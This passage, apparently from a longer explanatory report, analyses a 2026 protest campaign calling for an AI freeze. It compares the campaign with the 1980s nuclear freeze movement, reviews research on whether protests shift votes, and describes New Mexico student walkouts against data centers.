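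The walkouts fit the first step, and the 22 partner groups gave Irreplaceable a head start on the second. The third step looks realistic too. Cappelletti reported that by September 2026, possible presidential candidates such as Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California were already releasing AI plans. Waiting for a new president also makes sense because Trump would probably veto the law the group wants.

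The last step is the hardest. The first hundred days after the next inauguration end in late April 2029, about eight months before the group's deadline of January 1, 2030. Federal agencies usually take a year or more to propose a rule, collect public comments and issue a final version, and a new department would have to hire staff first. Congress could save time by writing the main limits into the law itself, as the Sanders-Casar bill does with its immediate pause.

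The timetable is also somewhat at odds with the warnings. The researcher cited in Irreplaceable's September sign-up form feared what AI might do by the end of the decade. For anyone who takes that fear seriously, rules that take effect in January 2030 would come very late. This may be why the group added the demand for an immediate freeze, but it has not explained how the freeze would happen sooner than the rest of its plan.

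### What the nuclear freeze won

The nuclear freeze movement, Irreplaceable's chosen precedent, shows that such a movement can grow fast and still win little of what it demands. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That year activists put the idea on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts, where 59 percent of voters approved it (Lovely 2026, *Freeze AI!*). Later ballot measures covered about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. The movement came out of the antiwar left but drew in retired admirals, labor unions and supporters of a balanced budget. Catholic bishops were among its most important backers.

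In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but the Senate rejected a freeze that October. Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan in 1984. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until about 1986. No government adopted the freeze Forsberg proposed.

The campaign may still have had a large indirect effect. Reagan softened his language about nuclear war and began negotiating seriously, and in 1987 he and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The treaty went further than a freeze, since both countries destroyed weapons they already had. Some historians give the movement much of the credit. Others emphasize Gorbachev, the Soviet economy or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. These causes are very hard to separate.

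The AI campaign has copied the simple slogan and the broad alliance, but not Forsberg's insistence that both sides stop together. She thought the public distrusted unilateral measures, and a bilateral freeze let her answer anyone who asked about the Soviets. "Freeze AI Now" doesn't provide a similar answer. The Massachusetts organizers could copy the ballot measure more easily. A vote on a national freeze would only be advisory, but thousands of votes would be better evidence of support than dozens of people at the State House.

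### Whether protests change votes

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because large protests happen where people already care about the issue. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) addresses this problem by studying the effect of rain on the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States that day, and rain kept people at home in some places. The paper compares those places with others that were equally likely to get rain but stayed dry.

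Dry weather led to bigger rallies, a stronger local movement and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester added well over one Republican vote. Members of Congress from places with larger rallies also voted more conservatively afterward. Since the rain was close to random, this is good evidence that the rallies themselves made a difference.

*The Power of Youth* (Marc Fabel and colleagues, 2022) studies school strikes, which are closer to the October walkouts. The researchers used phone location data and records of nearly 4,000 climate protests to estimate how many young Germans took part in Fridays for Future in 2019. The Green Party gained votes in areas where more of them took part, even though most of the strikers were too young to vote. Parents seem to have picked up their children's concerns, and local newspapers wrote more about the environment. The researchers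 had no natural experiment as clean as rainfall, but they got similar results with several methods.

Both findings are encouraging for Irreplaceable, but both movements were far larger. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, and the German students went on strike week after week. If the effect is roughly proportional to the number of protesters, a rally of 60 people in a state of 7 million would have far too small an effect to notice in an election. The Tea Party and the German strikers could also help an existing party that agreed with them, but voters who want an AI freeze don't yet have such an obvious choice. The October walkouts could matter more by recruiting people who organize bigger protests later, as the Tea Party study suggests the first rallies did.

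### What followed October 20

It is unclear whether any lawmaker, AI company or college responded directly to the October 20 protesters. OpenAI published its proposal for limits six weeks later, but that is weak evidence that the protesters influenced it. Its employees had been calling for a slower pace since July, and in September Altman had spoken about losing control. The Sanders-Casar bill came before the walkouts, so it can't be a result of them.

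The students who walked out in New Mexico on October 27 did get an answer before they left class. Youth United for Climate Crisis Action led the protests under the name "Pull the Plug on AI." Hendricks counted more than 100 marchers in Albuquerque, while students from an arts school marched to the state capitol in Santa Fe and others rallied in Las Cruces. KUNM's *Students walk out of class to protest data centers* (2026) reports that hundreds of students left class in Santa Fe and Albuquerque, some in Halloween costumes.

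They targeted Project Jupiter, a huge data center under construction in Santa Teresa, and a permitting bill that Senator Martin Heinrich had introduced with two Republicans and another Democrat. The organizers said the bill would gut environmental protections and consultation with tribes. Heinrich's spokesperson replied that it was the only bill in Congress that forced data centers to pay their fair share for energy, and pointed to provisions that protect consultation. Under the bill, data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more would have to cover their transmission costs.

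Heinrich didn't give in, but the students were harder to ignore because they had named a bill, a building and a senator whose office they could walk to. There is no evidence that the October 20 protest inspired them. The weekend before, their group had gathered more than 100 people from 20 organizations to prepare a campaign for a statewide ban on data centers. Such a ban could protect New Mexico's water, but companies could build in Texas and train the same models there.
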